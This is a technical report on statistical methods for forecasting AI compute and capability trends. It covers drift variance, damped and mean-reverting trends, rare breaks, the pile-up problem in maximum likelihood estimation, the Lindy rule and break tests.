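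Keeping the growth rate constant did little harm elsewhere. The median error one step ahead was 2.9% with a constant rate and 3.6% with a changing one, and at eight steps it was 11.6% against 15.7%. The changing rate had a slightly lower median error at 18 steps, 24.4% against 25.1%, and was more accurate on more of the individual series at two to eight steps. Inder and Snyder concluded that structural change often moves the level of a series without necessarily changing its growth rate, which in this report's terms means that growth shocks are more common than trend shifts.

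This is good evidence that a drift term rarely improves the central forecast, but much weaker evidence that forecasters can leave drift out of their intervals. Drift averages zero, so it affects the width of a forecast far more than its center, and Inder and Snyder did not compare widths. An estimated drift variance of zero is also weak evidence that the growth rate is fixed. The manual page for R's structural time series function on RDocumentation warns that such estimates are not uncommon.

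Inder and Snyder also tested a model in which the level itself returns to a fixed straight line after each disturbance. On the yearly series, its median error six years ahead was 15.5%, compared with 7.5% for Holt's method. Forecasters who expect AI progress to catch up with its old trend line after a slow year are making a similar assumption.

A model can forecast well one year ahead and badly at long range. Saligari and Snyder (1996), in *Trends, Lead Times and Forecasting*, fitted the local linear trend model to 14 yearly US economic series, the longest starting in 1860. The model had the smallest median error for 13 series when forecasting one year ahead, but for only five when forecasting 18 years ahead.

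The worst case was the velocity of money, the rate at which money changes hands. The local linear trend model's median error 18 years ahead was 18.8%, compared with 3.0% for another model whose level and growth rate were chosen for how well they predicted four years ahead. Saligari and Snyder suggest that business cycles had distorted the estimated growth rate. A couple of strong years raised the estimate, and the forecast extended that higher rate indefinitely. A cluster of AI releases or a new generation of chips could distort AI forecasts in the same way.

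The way forecasters fit these models is part of the problem. In *Fitting State-space Model for Long-term Prediction of the Log-likelihood* (2022), standard maximum likelihood gave a trend model the smallest one-step errors on the test data but the largest errors at long range. Choosing the variances to predict two or more steps ahead improved the long-range forecasts, and a two-step target worked about as well as a twenty-step one.

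### A growth rate that returns to a long-run mean

The local linear trend model lets the growth rate wander without limit. Scott (2017), in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, describes an alternative that keeps the equation for the level but changes the one for the growth rate:

$$g_{t+1} = D + \rho\,(g_t - D) + \zeta_t$$

$D$ is the long-run growth rate, and $\rho$, the persistence, is the fraction of any departure from $D$ that remains a year later. With $\rho=0.8$, half of a departure is gone after about three years. With $\rho=1$, the equation reduces to the local linear trend model.

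A one-unit change in the growth rate now adds $1$ to the level in the first year, $\rho$ in the second, $\rho^2$ in the third, and so on, instead of the same amount each year. In the compute example, with $\rho=0.8$, the drift term at ten years falls from 1.82 to 0.61 OOM². Errors in the estimate of today's growth rate fade as well. If the forecaster knows $D$, the standard deviation falls from 1.52 to 0.94 OOM at ten years, but only from 0.35 to 0.33 OOM at three years.

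The growth rate also stays within plausible limits. Its long-run mean is 0.7 OOM a year, and 90% of the time it is between 0.48 and 0.92 OOM a year (a factor of 3 to 8.3 a year), however far ahead the forecast extends.

In Scott's example, a 360-day forecast of the S&P 500 share index from the local linear trend model gave a small probability that the index would close near zero. The mean-reverting model had a similar central forecast but much more believable error bars. *Semilocal Linear Trend*, the R Documentation manual page for the mean-reverting model, also describes it as more useful for long-term forecasting.

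The S&P example makes the local linear trend model look worse than it would for yearly AI data. At 360 daily steps, the multiplier on the drift variance is about 15 million. At ten yearly steps it is 285. A tiny error in a daily drift variance is therefore enough to ruin a one-year forecast. (Changing the time step also changes what each variance means, so a forecaster can't simply carry a daily value over to a yearly model.)

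The bigger difficulty for AI is choosing the long-run growth rate, $D$. Suppose that the ECI is now growing at 14 points a year and persistence is 0.8. If the long-run rate is also 14, the expected gain over ten years is 140 points. If it is the 6 points a year seen before reasoning models, the expected gain is 96. Assuming mean reversion therefore doesn't narrow the forecast much for someone who can't choose between these two rates.

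The same is true of compute. If the forecaster's uncertainty about $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year, the ten-year standard deviation rises to about 1.45 OOM, nearly as large as before.

Persistence is also hard to measure. Raising $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the ten-year drift term from 0.61 to 1.35 OOM², and departures from the mean would then take more than 13 years to halve. The two values are hard to tell apart in a record shorter than that. Mean reversion is most convincing where something outside the series pulls growth back. For example, if one company's spending grows unusually fast for a few years, impatient investors or a limited supply of chips may slow it down.

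### Damped trends

A damped trend is mean reversion with a long-run growth rate of zero. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, introduced a version of Holt's method in which each forecast year contributes a smaller multiple of today's growth rate:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \mu_T + g_T\,(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)$$

If the damping factor $\phi$ is below 1, the forecast levels off at $\mu_T + g_T\phi/(1-\phi)$. Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series because earlier work had found that straight-line trends tended to overshoot at long range. Damping reduced the average error 18 steps ahead from 24.8% to 21.7%, without reducing short-range accuracy. Twenty years later, Gardner (2005) concluded in *Exponential smoothing* that applying a damped trend to every series was still difficult to beat.

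That is an impressive record for a simple method, but it comes largely from quarterly and monthly data with erratic trends. In a sample of 111 series, the fitting procedure chose damping for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20% of the 20 yearly ones. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, and on them the two methods were about equally accurate on average. AI compute and capability look much more like those yearly series.

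The damping factor greatly affects forecasts of fast-growing quantities. Starting from growth of 0.7 OOM a year, an undamped forecast adds 7 OOM in ten years. A forecast with $\phi=0.98$ adds 6.3 OOM, and one with $\phi=0.9$ adds 4.1, lower than the undamped forecast by a factor of nearly 800. With $\phi=0.9$, total growth could never exceed 6.3 OOM over any period. The old ECI line was already far too low by June 2026, and damping would have made it even lower.

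A forecaster may have good reasons to expect AI growth to slow. Those reasons should determine when it slows and by how much, because a factor tuned on sales and inventory data cannot determine either.

### Rare breaks

In the local linear trend model, the growth rate changes a little every year. The history of AI looks more like long stretches of steady growth with an occasional bend, such as the slowdown in compute around 2018 or the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. A break process represents this pattern directly by giving the growth rate a probability $p$ each year of jumping by a random amount with standard deviation $s$, and otherwise keeping it the same.

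If $ps^2$ equals the drift variance, the two models have the same forecast variance at every horizon. With a 10% chance of a break each year, matching the compute example requires breaks with a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM a year. But the forecasts have different shapes. The break model gives a 39% chance that no break will occur in time to affect the level ten years ahead, in which case the standard deviation is only 0.69 OOM. Overall, its outcome has about a 63% chance of falling within 1 OOM of the central forecast, compared with 49% under steady drift, but errors larger than 4 OOM are about three times as likely.

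The break model gives a narrower 50% interval than the other model, but a wider range for anyone preparing for extreme outcomes. The two models have the same variance, so reporting only standard deviations would hide this difference.

Some breaks can be expected at a particular time. Training runs have been getting longer, which has added about 0.15 OOM a year to compute growth. If they stop getting longer around 2027, as Epoch AI expects, and developers do nothing to compensate, growth would fall from 0.7 to about 0.55 OOM a year, removing about 1.3 OOM over the nine years after 2027. A break model can include a high probability of a slowdown in that year, whereas under ordinary drift a slowdown is no more likely then than in any other year, and no more likely than a speed-up.

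The weakness of this approach is that breaks are rare, so there is little data for estimating $p$. One break in seven years is consistent, at 90% confidence, with a true frequency from less than one a century to two every three years. Most of the information about $p$ will therefore have to come from other technologies or from judgment. Even counting past breaks requires deciding which apparent changes in the trend are real and which are noise.

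### Mostly tiny changes, with a few large ones

Forecasters can use shrinkage models to allow for both constant small drift and rare jumps in the growth rate. These models give each change in the rate its own variance, with a prior distribution that pulls most changes close to zero but lets a few stay large.

Cho, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *dsp*, describe software for several models of this kind. In its trend filter, the second difference of the level, which is the yearly change in the growth rate, has the distribution

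$$\zeta_t \sim N(0,\,e^{v_t})$$

where $v_t$ is the sum of an overall setting, shared by all years, and a local part that lets a particular year escape the shrinkage. One choice of local part gives the horseshoe prior, in which the standard deviation of each change is a common scale multiplied by a random factor. Half of these factors are below 1, but about 6% are above 10. If the common scale is 0.01 OOM, the growth rate typically moves by less than that in a year. Over nine years, though, there is about a 45% chance of at least one year in which the scale of the change exceeds 0.1.

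Cho and colleagues' main version, the dynamic horseshoe, also links neighbouring years, so a large change makes another more likely soon afterwards. That might suit AI if one new training method tends to lead to others. Their changepoint model adds a separate component for isolated outliers, which could stop one bad measurement from looking like two opposite shifts in trend.

When the trend filter works on second differences, it has no separate term for one-time shocks to growth. If a new generation of chips raises the level permanently without changing the later growth rate, the filter can fit this only as a jump in the growth rate followed by an equal jump back. A forecast made between the two jumps would extend the temporary rate for years. Adding such a term, as the local linear trend model does, avoids the problem.

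The horseshoe also has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, so the formula for $V(h)$ no longer applies. The forecaster has to simulate many possible futures and take the interval from their percentiles. Extreme percentiles will depend heavily on the prior, since a short record provides little information about the largest possible change.

A related approach lets the size of ordinary shocks vary over time. *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl* (2025) uses it for inflation, because normally distributed shocks with constant variance fail to capture structural breaks when inflation is high. In its model, the logarithm of each shock's size follows a random walk, so forecasts widen after turbulent periods. This helps when uncertainty rises and falls, but it would not by itself turn a single growth shock into a lasting change in the growth rate.

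### Averaging over the assumptions

With so little data, committing to one of these models may be the largest source of false confidence. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019) write in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* that intervals from exponential smoothing often become too wide to be informative as the horizon grows. They add that common models with a stable average growth rate often produce intervals that are too narrow, because the intervals ignore uncertainty about the parameters and the model.

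They compare several remedies, including a method by the economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson that forecasts average growth over 10 to 75 years using three families of models. In the first, growth is short-run noise around a slowly wandering mean, which amounts to the local linear trend model without transitory noise. In the second, growth returns to its mean very slowly. The third has long memory, meaning the influence of past shocks fades more slowly than under ordinary mean reversion. The method uses only the slow movements in the data and averages the forecasts over a wide grid of parameter values, weighted by how well those values fit the data.

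Chudý and colleagues tested the intervals on US stock returns and found that Müller and Watson's contained the outcome more often than those from the team's preferred method, but were wider. For the volatility of returns, Müller and Watson's intervals were narrower but contained the outcome less often. The stated coverage of a Bayesian average holds only on average over the prior, so the actual coverage can be lower if the prior gave the real process a low probability. Müller and Watson offer a more conservative version that guards against this.

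A simple way to apply the same idea to AI is to simulate the compute example under steady drift, mean reversion and rare breaks, then pool the results. The weights will be partly a matter of judgment, but equal weights at least avoid implying that a few years of data have settled which model is right.

### Ceilings and feedback

All of these models treat future changes in the growth rate as random, but some of the most important possible changes depend on how far AI has already come. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts AI models on a common ability scale, estimates growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and extrapolates to October 2028. It also warns that this extrapolation ignores the causes of the trend. Slower growth in compute could reduce the rate, and AI systems that contribute to AI research could raise it.

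A ceiling makes growth slow down as the quantity approaches some maximum $K$. In the simplest S-shaped curve, the growth rate of a quantity $X$ is its initial rate multiplied by $1-X/K$. Suppose training compute grows at 0.7 OOM a year and the ceiling is 3 OOM above today's level. Annual growth over the next six years would be 0.70, 0.69, 0.66, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.09 OOM. After three years, the total would be only 0.05 OOM below what constant growth would give, a third of a typical growth shock, but growth would almost stop over the following three years.

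The local linear trend model would forecast this slowdown badly. With drift of 0.08 OOM a year, the growth rate's fall from 0.66 to 0.09 in three years is a four-standard-deviation event. Increasing the drift variance until such a fall becomes likely would make an equally sudden acceleration just as likely. The early part of the curve is almost straight, so historical data give very little information about where the ceiling is. Estimates of the ceiling have to come from evidence about power, chips, money or whatever else imposes the limit.

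*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows the risk of inferring a ceiling from the fitted curve itself. It models METR's time horizons as the combined result of base models and reasoning, each with its own growth curve. Of three curve shapes, the S-shaped one fitted the past data best by far. The paper therefore projected in February 2026 that reasoning would soon pass its point of fastest growth and that capabilities would plateau in the near future. It acknowledges that its model has a plateau built in unless there is another breakthrough.

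The plateau has not appeared so far, and in November the top ECI score was above its earlier trend. A breakthrough on the scale of reasoning might explain this within the paper's framework, but then the forecast depends on how often breakthroughs happen, which can't be determined from how well the model fits past data.

If AI systems speed up AI research, the resulting feedback instead raises the growth rate as capability improves. Suppose a capability measure grows 0.7 OOM in the first year, and each OOM gained raises the annual growth rate by 10% of that starting rate. After three years the total gain is 2.25 OOM, compared with 2.1 without feedback, and ordinary growth shocks could easily hide the difference. After ten years the gain is 9.7 OOM, compared with 7 without feedback.

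Feedback therefore raises the centre of the distribution and stretches its upper side, neither of which a symmetric drift term can do. Both effects can enter the equation for the level as a factor $f$ that depends on how far progress has gone:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + g_t\,f(\mu_t) + \eta_t$$

Setting $f$ to 1 everywhere gives the local linear trend model. Near a ceiling, $f$ falls towards zero, and under feedback it rises with the level. If the evidence for a limit or feedback is uncertain, the forecaster can simulate futures with and without it and weight each set by its probability. The drift variance should be smaller than in a model without $f$, because $f$ explains some of the past changes in growth that drift would otherwise have to account for.

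## Estimating the size of trend shifts from a short record

The compute example assumed that the growth rate drifts with a standard deviation of 0.08 OOM a year. This number is hard to estimate from data because a lasting change in growth takes years to stand out from annual noise, and AI records cover few years. The usual statistical method often gives an estimate of exactly zero even when the growth rate does drift.

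### Turning surprises into a likelihood

That method uses the Kalman filter, an algorithm that works through a series one observation at a time. It forecasts each observation, then uses the forecast error to update its estimates of the level and growth rate.

If compute has no transitory noise, each year's growth equals the growth rate plus a growth shock, so the filter only needs to track the growth rate. Let $P$ be the variance of the error in the forecast growth rate, and $\sigma_\eta^2$ the variance of growth shocks. The surprise $v$ then has variance $F = P + \sigma_\eta^2$, and the filter adds a fraction $K = P/F$ of the surprise to its estimate of the growth rate. This reduces the error variance to $P(1-K)$. The filter then adds the drift variance, because the growth rate may change before the next observation.

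The gain $K$ is the fraction of each forecast error that the filter adds to its estimate of annual growth. With growth shocks of 0.15 OOM and drift of 0.08 OOM, $K$ settles at 0.41. If the filter predicts growth of 0.70 OOM and compute grows by 1.00 OOM, the estimate rises to 0.82 OOM. If the forecaster instead sets the drift to zero and has ten earlier years of data, $K$ is only 1/11 and the estimate rises to 0.73 OOM.

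The surprises also show how well a given set of variances fits the record. With normally distributed errors, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t\left[\ln(2\pi F_t) + \frac{v_t^2}{F_t}\right]$$

The first term lowers the likelihood when the forecasts are needlessly wide, and the second lowers it when surprises are large for their expected size. Maximum likelihood estimation runs the filter with many sets of variances and keeps the one with the highest likelihood.

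Growth after a surprise helps distinguish drift from noise. If the 1.00 OOM year is followed by another, those two years are 3.7 times as likely with drift of 0.08 as with a fixed rate. If growth falls to 0.40 OOM instead, the two explanations are about equally likely. By contrast, with transitory noise, a score that is too high raises measured growth in one year and lowers it in the next.

These patterns are hard to detect in short records. With growth shocks alone, successive changes in yearly growth have a correlation of −0.50, because an unusually good year produces a rise followed by a fall. Drift of 0.08 moves the correlation only to −0.44. Ten years of growth contain only nine such changes, so the correlation can be estimated to within about 0.25 at best, which is too imprecise to detect a difference of 0.06.

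### Ten years contain one good comparison

Another way to look for drift is to split the ten years in half and compare average growth in the two halves. Growth shocks give the difference between the averages a standard deviation of

$$0.15\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} = 0.095 \text{ OOM a year}$$

Drift affects the difference by an amount that depends on when the rate changes. A change between the fifth and sixth years counts in full, because it affects all of the second half and none of the first. A change one year earlier or later counts for 0.8, and the weights fall to 0.2 at either end of the record. The squares of the nine weights add up to 3.4, so drift contributes a standard deviation of

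$$0.08\sqrt{3.4} = 0.148 \text{ OOM a year}$$

Together, drift and growth shocks give the difference a standard deviation of 0.175. The forecaster has to decide from one observed difference whether the standard deviation is 0.095 or 0.175, and a difference of 0.1 would be unremarkable in either case.

Suppose average growth in the two halves of the record differs by 0.175 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. This comparison alone gives a 90% confidence interval for the standard deviation of drift that runs from zero to about 1.5 OOM a year. The upper limit is implausibly high because even very large drift will occasionally leave the two averages close together.

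Shorter comparisons within the record help measure the noise but contain little information about drift. Müller and Watson (2019), in *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, break a series into waves of different lengths. The slowest wave goes from peak to trough over the whole record, so measuring it is nearly the same as comparing the two halves. In the compute example, drift makes the variance of this wave 3.9 times what growth shocks alone would produce. The ratio falls to 1.7, 1.3 and 1.2 for the next three waves, which compare shorter stretches of the record.

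### Why the estimate is often exactly zero

The split-halves example also shows where zeros come from. Subtracting the noise variance from the squared difference $d^2$, and dividing by 3.4, gives an estimate of the drift variance:

$$\hat\sigma_\zeta^2 = \frac{d^2 - 0.009}{3.4}$$

If the halves differ by less than 0.095, the formula gives a negative variance. A variance can't be negative, so the best allowed estimate is zero. With true drift of 0.08, the estimate is zero 41% of the time. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a page of replication programs, gives the same explanation for zero estimates from the full likelihood, whose maximum can lie at a negative variance.

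Econometricians call this the pile-up problem, because so many estimates pile up at zero. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, showed that its severity depends on

$$\lambda = T\,\frac{\text{standard deviation of drift}}{\text{standard deviation of noise}}$$

where $T$ is the number of observations. In the compute example, $\lambda$ is $10 \times 0.08/0.15$, or about 5.3. The table gives the chance of an estimate of exactly zero in Stock and Watson's simulations.

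| True $\lambda$ | Maximum likelihood, starting rate estimated | Maximum likelihood, starting rate averaged over | Median-unbiased (QLR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

The first two columns differ only in how they treat the growth rate at the start of the record. One uses the best-fitting starting rate, and the other averages the likelihood over all possible starting rates. Forecasters should check which version their software uses, because at $\lambda=5$ the choice almost doubles the chance of a zero estimate.

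An estimate of zero leaves drift out of the forecast altogether, and drift was the largest source of ten-year uncertainty in the compute example.

### The median-unbiased estimator

Stock and Watson's remedy is to estimate $\lambda$ from a test for instability instead of from the likelihood. One such test, the Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR), considers many possible break dates. For each date, it measures how much better separate averages before and after the date fit the growth data than a single average does. The test statistic is the largest improvement. More drift tends to produce a larger statistic, so Stock and Watson simulated the median statistic for each value of $\lambda$. The estimate is the $\lambda$ whose median matches the statistic in the actual data.

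For example, the median QLR statistic is 5.69 when $\lambda$ is 5 and 6.68 when $\lambda$ is 6. A statistic of 6.0 therefore gives an estimate of about 5.3 for $\lambda$, which means drift of 0.08 for ten years of compute growth. The estimate is still zero if the statistic is below 3.2, its median when there is no drift.

The estimator is median-unbiased, meaning its estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. At $\lambda=5$, the two versions of maximum likelihood give estimates that are too low 77% and 64% of the time.

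Stock and Watson applied their method to quarterly data on growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995. One version of maximum likelihood put the drift in trend growth at exactly zero, implying a constant 1.8% a year. The largest of six median-unbiased estimates implied that trend growth fell from 2.25% in the 1950s to 1.36% in the early 1990s. But the 90% confidence interval for that estimate ran from zero to almost five times the estimate, and another of the six was zero, so the data could not show whether trend growth had drifted at all.

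*Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (2020) argues that pile-up is a nuisance that matters only when someone has to distinguish a very small variance from zero. It also points out that median-unbiased estimates can be inefficient when drift is large. At $\lambda=10$, for instance, maximum likelihood can reach the same precision with as little as 65% of the data.

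That distinction matters for ten-year AI forecasts, because they multiply the drift variance by 285. The loss of efficiency is also small near $\lambda=5$, where Stock and Watson found the QLR-based estimator and the better version of maximum likelihood almost equally precise. A forecaster could reasonably calculate both estimates and treat a zero from either as weak evidence of no drift.

TomDoan warns in *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, a forum post accompanying the replication programs, that the published lookup table has considerable error because it relies on 5,000 simulations. He offers an expanded version. The table and the estimator's theory also assume long records, and Stock and Watson simulated 500 observations. For ten yearly observations, it is safer to simulate a new table with the actual sample size and known measurement errors.

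### Why monthly data add little

Switching from yearly to monthly data would give 120 observations instead of 10, but they would cover the same ten years. Each month's growth, expressed as a yearly rate, is noisier than a full year's growth by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$. The growth rate also has less time to drift in a month, so the standard deviation of drift falls by the same factor. The ratio of drift to noise is therefore 12 times smaller, which cancels the twelvefold increase in $T$, so $\lambda$ is still 5.3 and the chance of a zero estimate hardly changes.

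Monthly data help measure the noise if the monthly shocks are independent. But AI releases come in clusters and buyers adopt new chips in waves, so several above-trend months may come in a row. A model that treats those months as independent will underestimate the noise in yearly averages and attribute some of it to drift.

Müller and Watson use 285 quarters of US productivity growth to illustrate how hard it is to estimate the size of trend shifts from a short record. The data span only seven decades, and 15 numbers summarize all the movements that last about ten years or more. Müller and Watson's 90% range for the standard deviation of drift runs from 0.002 to 0.193 percentage points a quarter, nearly a factor of 100.

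For AI capabilities, monthly observations mostly don't exist, and interpolating between records doesn't create them.

### Evidence from other technologies

With so little information in the record, the forecast will depend on the prior, the distribution of plausible drift variances that the forecaster starts with. Even a flat prior requires a choice, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Müller and Watson show this with 226 years of dollar-pound exchange rates. The median half-life of shocks is 12 years under a prior that is flat in the correlation from one year to the next, and 37 years under one that is flat in the half-life itself. A forecaster must likewise choose between a flat prior on the drift variance and one on its logarithm.

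A better prior would come from technologies with longer histories, such as the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is also useful here. It looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the energy of explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a jump of over a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

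A jump of this kind may be a growth shock rather than a trend shift. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. Superconductivity did see a trend shift. After the discovery of a new superconducting material in 1987, the record temperature went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7.

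According to a summary post by AI Impacts, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The post describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, jumps and changes in the growth rate tend to occur together, whereas the local linear trend model assumes that they are independent. Long-range forecast intervals should then be wider than that model implies.

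These frequencies are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes the results as a loose upper bound. It was also looking for unusually fast progress, so the results are poor evidence about slowdowns.

Turning the 15 out of 38 into a yearly probability requires choosing whether to measure time in calendar years or in doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that each trend covered a century and doubled every ten years. If changes arrive at a steady rate per calendar year, the chance of one is about 0.5% a year. If they arrive at a steady rate per doubling, the chance for training compute is about 11% a year, because compute doubles ten times in a little over four years. New methods and hardware may arrive more often in a field that moves quickly, which supports the rate per doubling, but power plants and chip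 factories still take years to build, which supports the rate per calendar year. A prior for AI should be wide enough to include both rates.

Forecasters also need a prior on the size of a shift. The growth rate of book production rose about 2.4-fold after the printing press. The same increase in the growth rate of training compute would take it from 0.7 to 1.7 OOM a year. Few forecasters would call a shift of that size typical, but the example is a reason to give the prior a long upper tail.

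### How long should an unexplained trend last?

There is also a rule of thumb for the timing of the next shift. It says that a trend nobody understands has a median remaining life equal to the time since it last changed. If that time is $t$, the chance that the trend lasts at least another $h$ years is

$$\frac{t}{t+h}$$

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, uses the rule to argue against people who expect AI progress to level off soon but don't explain why. The post dates the current era of AI from 2019 and estimates that the trend will last about seven more years, with a 22% chance of a change within two years.

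The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The ECI's growth rate last changed in late 2024, about two years ago, which gives a median of two more years until the next change. For training compute, the slowdown around 2018 gives a median of eight more years and an 11% chance of a change in the next year. That is close to the 10% in the rare-break example, but the agreement depends on counting 2018 as the last real change.

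Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out when something can be expected to last as long again as it already has. "As long again" can refer to the median or the mean remaining life, and the two versions conflict. If the median equals the current age, the mean is infinite, and if the mean equals the current age, the median is only 0.41 times that age. For a seven-year trend, using the mean version instead of the median version lowers the median remaining life from 7 years to 2.9 and raises the chance of a change within two years from 22% to 40%.

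A trend's age also has to provide some information about its future. It provides none if the yearly chance of a shift is constant and known, just as the age of an atom of a known radioactive isotope doesn't affect its chance of decaying. But if the chance is constant and unknown, each year without a shift is evidence that the chance is low. Ord shows that if every rate from zero to some maximum is equally likely at first, the median version of the rule emerges after a long enough wait.

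This argument holds only if the true chance of a shift could be very close to zero. If the chance must exceed some minimum, the effect eventually disappears. This is a serious objection for AI, since rapid growth keeps bringing the field closer to limits on power, chips and money. For example, training runs are expected to stop getting longer around 2027, a shift that the rule does not account for.

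In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) objects to the best-known justification for the rule, which comes from the physicist Richard Gott. Gott reasoned that an observer probably arrives at an unremarkable moment, so there is an even chance that the phenomenon is in the first half of its life. Caves accepts this when the phenomenon's age is unknown. Once the age is known, he argues, the forecast has to come from prior beliefs about how long such things last, and those beliefs produce Gott's formula only if they contain no natural timescale.

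Caves offered Gott two-to-one odds on a $1,000 bet for each of six dogs over ten years old, with Caves betting that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before reaching it.

Gott also predicted when 44 running Broadway plays would close, and his 95% intervals contained the closing dates of all 42 that had closed by 2016. But each interval's upper limit was about 1,500 times its lower limit. According to Ord, the rule is well calibrated over phenomena sampled at random moments, even when it is very inaccurate for individual cases. Forecasters rarely sample AI trends at random moments, since people tend to ask how long a trend will last just after something surprising has happened.

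The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for a trend with no known causes or limits, but evidence about either is a better guide. It also doesn't forecast the size or direction of a shift. If a simulation applies the rule mechanically, it fails at the first shift, because the time since the last change is then zero and the rule predicts another shift immediately. It would be better, as Ord's version suggests, to put a prior on the unknown yearly chance of a shift and update it with the whole record.

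### Reporting several drift variances

Neither the record nor the prior can determine the drift variance, so forecasters should show how much their results depend on it. Gospodinov, Lopez Gaffney and Ng had a similar problem with 129 years of US temperatures (*The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes*, 2026). The likelihood was almost the same for any standard deviation of trend shocks from 0.02 to 0.2, so they fixed the standard deviation and estimated everything else. They could use a single value because their main conclusions about the trend were similar across that range.

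Ten-year compute forecasts fare worse. The table is calculated for ten years of data, with growth shocks of 0.15 OOM and average growth that differs by 0.15 OOM a year between the two halves. The second column gives the likelihood of that difference under each drift, relative to its likelihood under the best-fitting drift of about 0.06. The other columns give the standard deviation of the forecast.

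| Drift (OOM a year) | Relative likelihood | 1 year ahead (OOM) | 5 years (OOM) | 10 years (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 3.39 |

The rows fit the data almost equally well, yet the ten-year standard deviation varies by a factor of five between them. With drift of 0.08 it is 1.90 OOM, compared with 1.52 in the earlier compute example. That example used the error in average growth since 2020, 0.05 OOM a year, as the error in today's rate. If the rate drifts by 0.08 a year, the average is a poor guide to the current rate, and even the Kalman filter can estimate next year's rate only to within about 0.125.

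The assumed drift can also change the central forecast. Suppose compute grew by 0.625 OOM in each of the first five years and 0.775 OOM in each of the last five. With no drift, the forecast uses the average of 0.70 OOM per year and adds 7.0 OOM over the next ten years. With drift of 0.08, it gives recent years much more weight and adds about 7.6 OOM. A published forecast should therefore list a central estimate and an interval for each drift value.

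A forecaster who needs a single distribution can pool the rows, weighting each by its prior probability times its likelihood. Even a modest weight on the largest drift will greatly increase the pooled variance. If the four rows had equal weight, the last would contribute about two-thirds of the average ten-year variance.

The growth rates that the last row allows can help set its weight. With drift of 0.16, the 90% range for the growth rate ten years from now runs from a decline of about 30% a year to growth of 36 times a year. If both extremes seem nearly impossible, that row deserves little weight, even though ten years of data can't rule it out.

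## Judging whether the trend has already shifted

A forecast depends on today's growth rate as well as the chance of future shifts, and today's rate may have changed too recently for anyone to be sure of it. Record ECI scores rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and have risen about 14 points a year since. Over five years, the difference between those rates is about 40 points, more than the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

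### Testing for a break

A break test compares how well one average growth rate fits the record with how well two do, one before a chosen date and one after it. If $S_0$ is the sum of squared errors with one rate, $S_1$ is the sum with two, and there are $n$ observations of growth, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{S_0-S_1}{S_1/(n-2)}$$

In a long record with constant growth, $F$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, provided the analyst picked the date without looking at the data.

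Analysts usually notice a bend and then test for a break at that date. This amounts to using the QLR statistic, the largest $F$ over all possible dates. With so many dates to choose from, one will often look like a break by chance. The 5% threshold for a date chosen in advance is 3.84. If growth never changed, the largest $F$ still exceeds that about 40% of the time, even when the analyst ignores dates in the first and last 15% of the record. A threshold of about 8.7 brings the false-alarm rate down to 5%.

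The higher threshold makes real shifts harder to detect. With ten years of compute growth and growth shocks of 0.15 OOM, average growth in the two halves must differ by at least 0.28 OOM a year to pass the test. A real shift of 0.2 OOM, which would cut growth from 5 times a year to about 3.2, would pass only about one time in five when tested at its true date. When it did pass, the estimated shift would be at least 40% too large, because smaller estimates fail the test.

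A test that ignores the last 15% of the record can't detect a recent break, so for the ECI from GPT-4 to November 2026, it would miss any break in the last six months.

Information criteria offer another way to choose between one rate and two. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(S/n) + k\ln n$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared errors and $k$ is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC wins, so a break has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its extra parameters. Akaike's criterion replaces $\ln n$ with 2 and so accepts breaks more readily in all but the shortest records. Analysts usually count the break date as one parameter, which can be too lenient because searching over dates finds chance bends more easily than adding one ordinary coefficient does.

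An analyst using either method can also mistake growth shocks for a break when fitting lines to the level of a series. Shocks move the level away from any straight line for years, so a bent line will fit better even though the long-run growth rate never changed.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, the second had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the third allowed at most one bend, at a date chosen by BIC. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a curve slightly faster than a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

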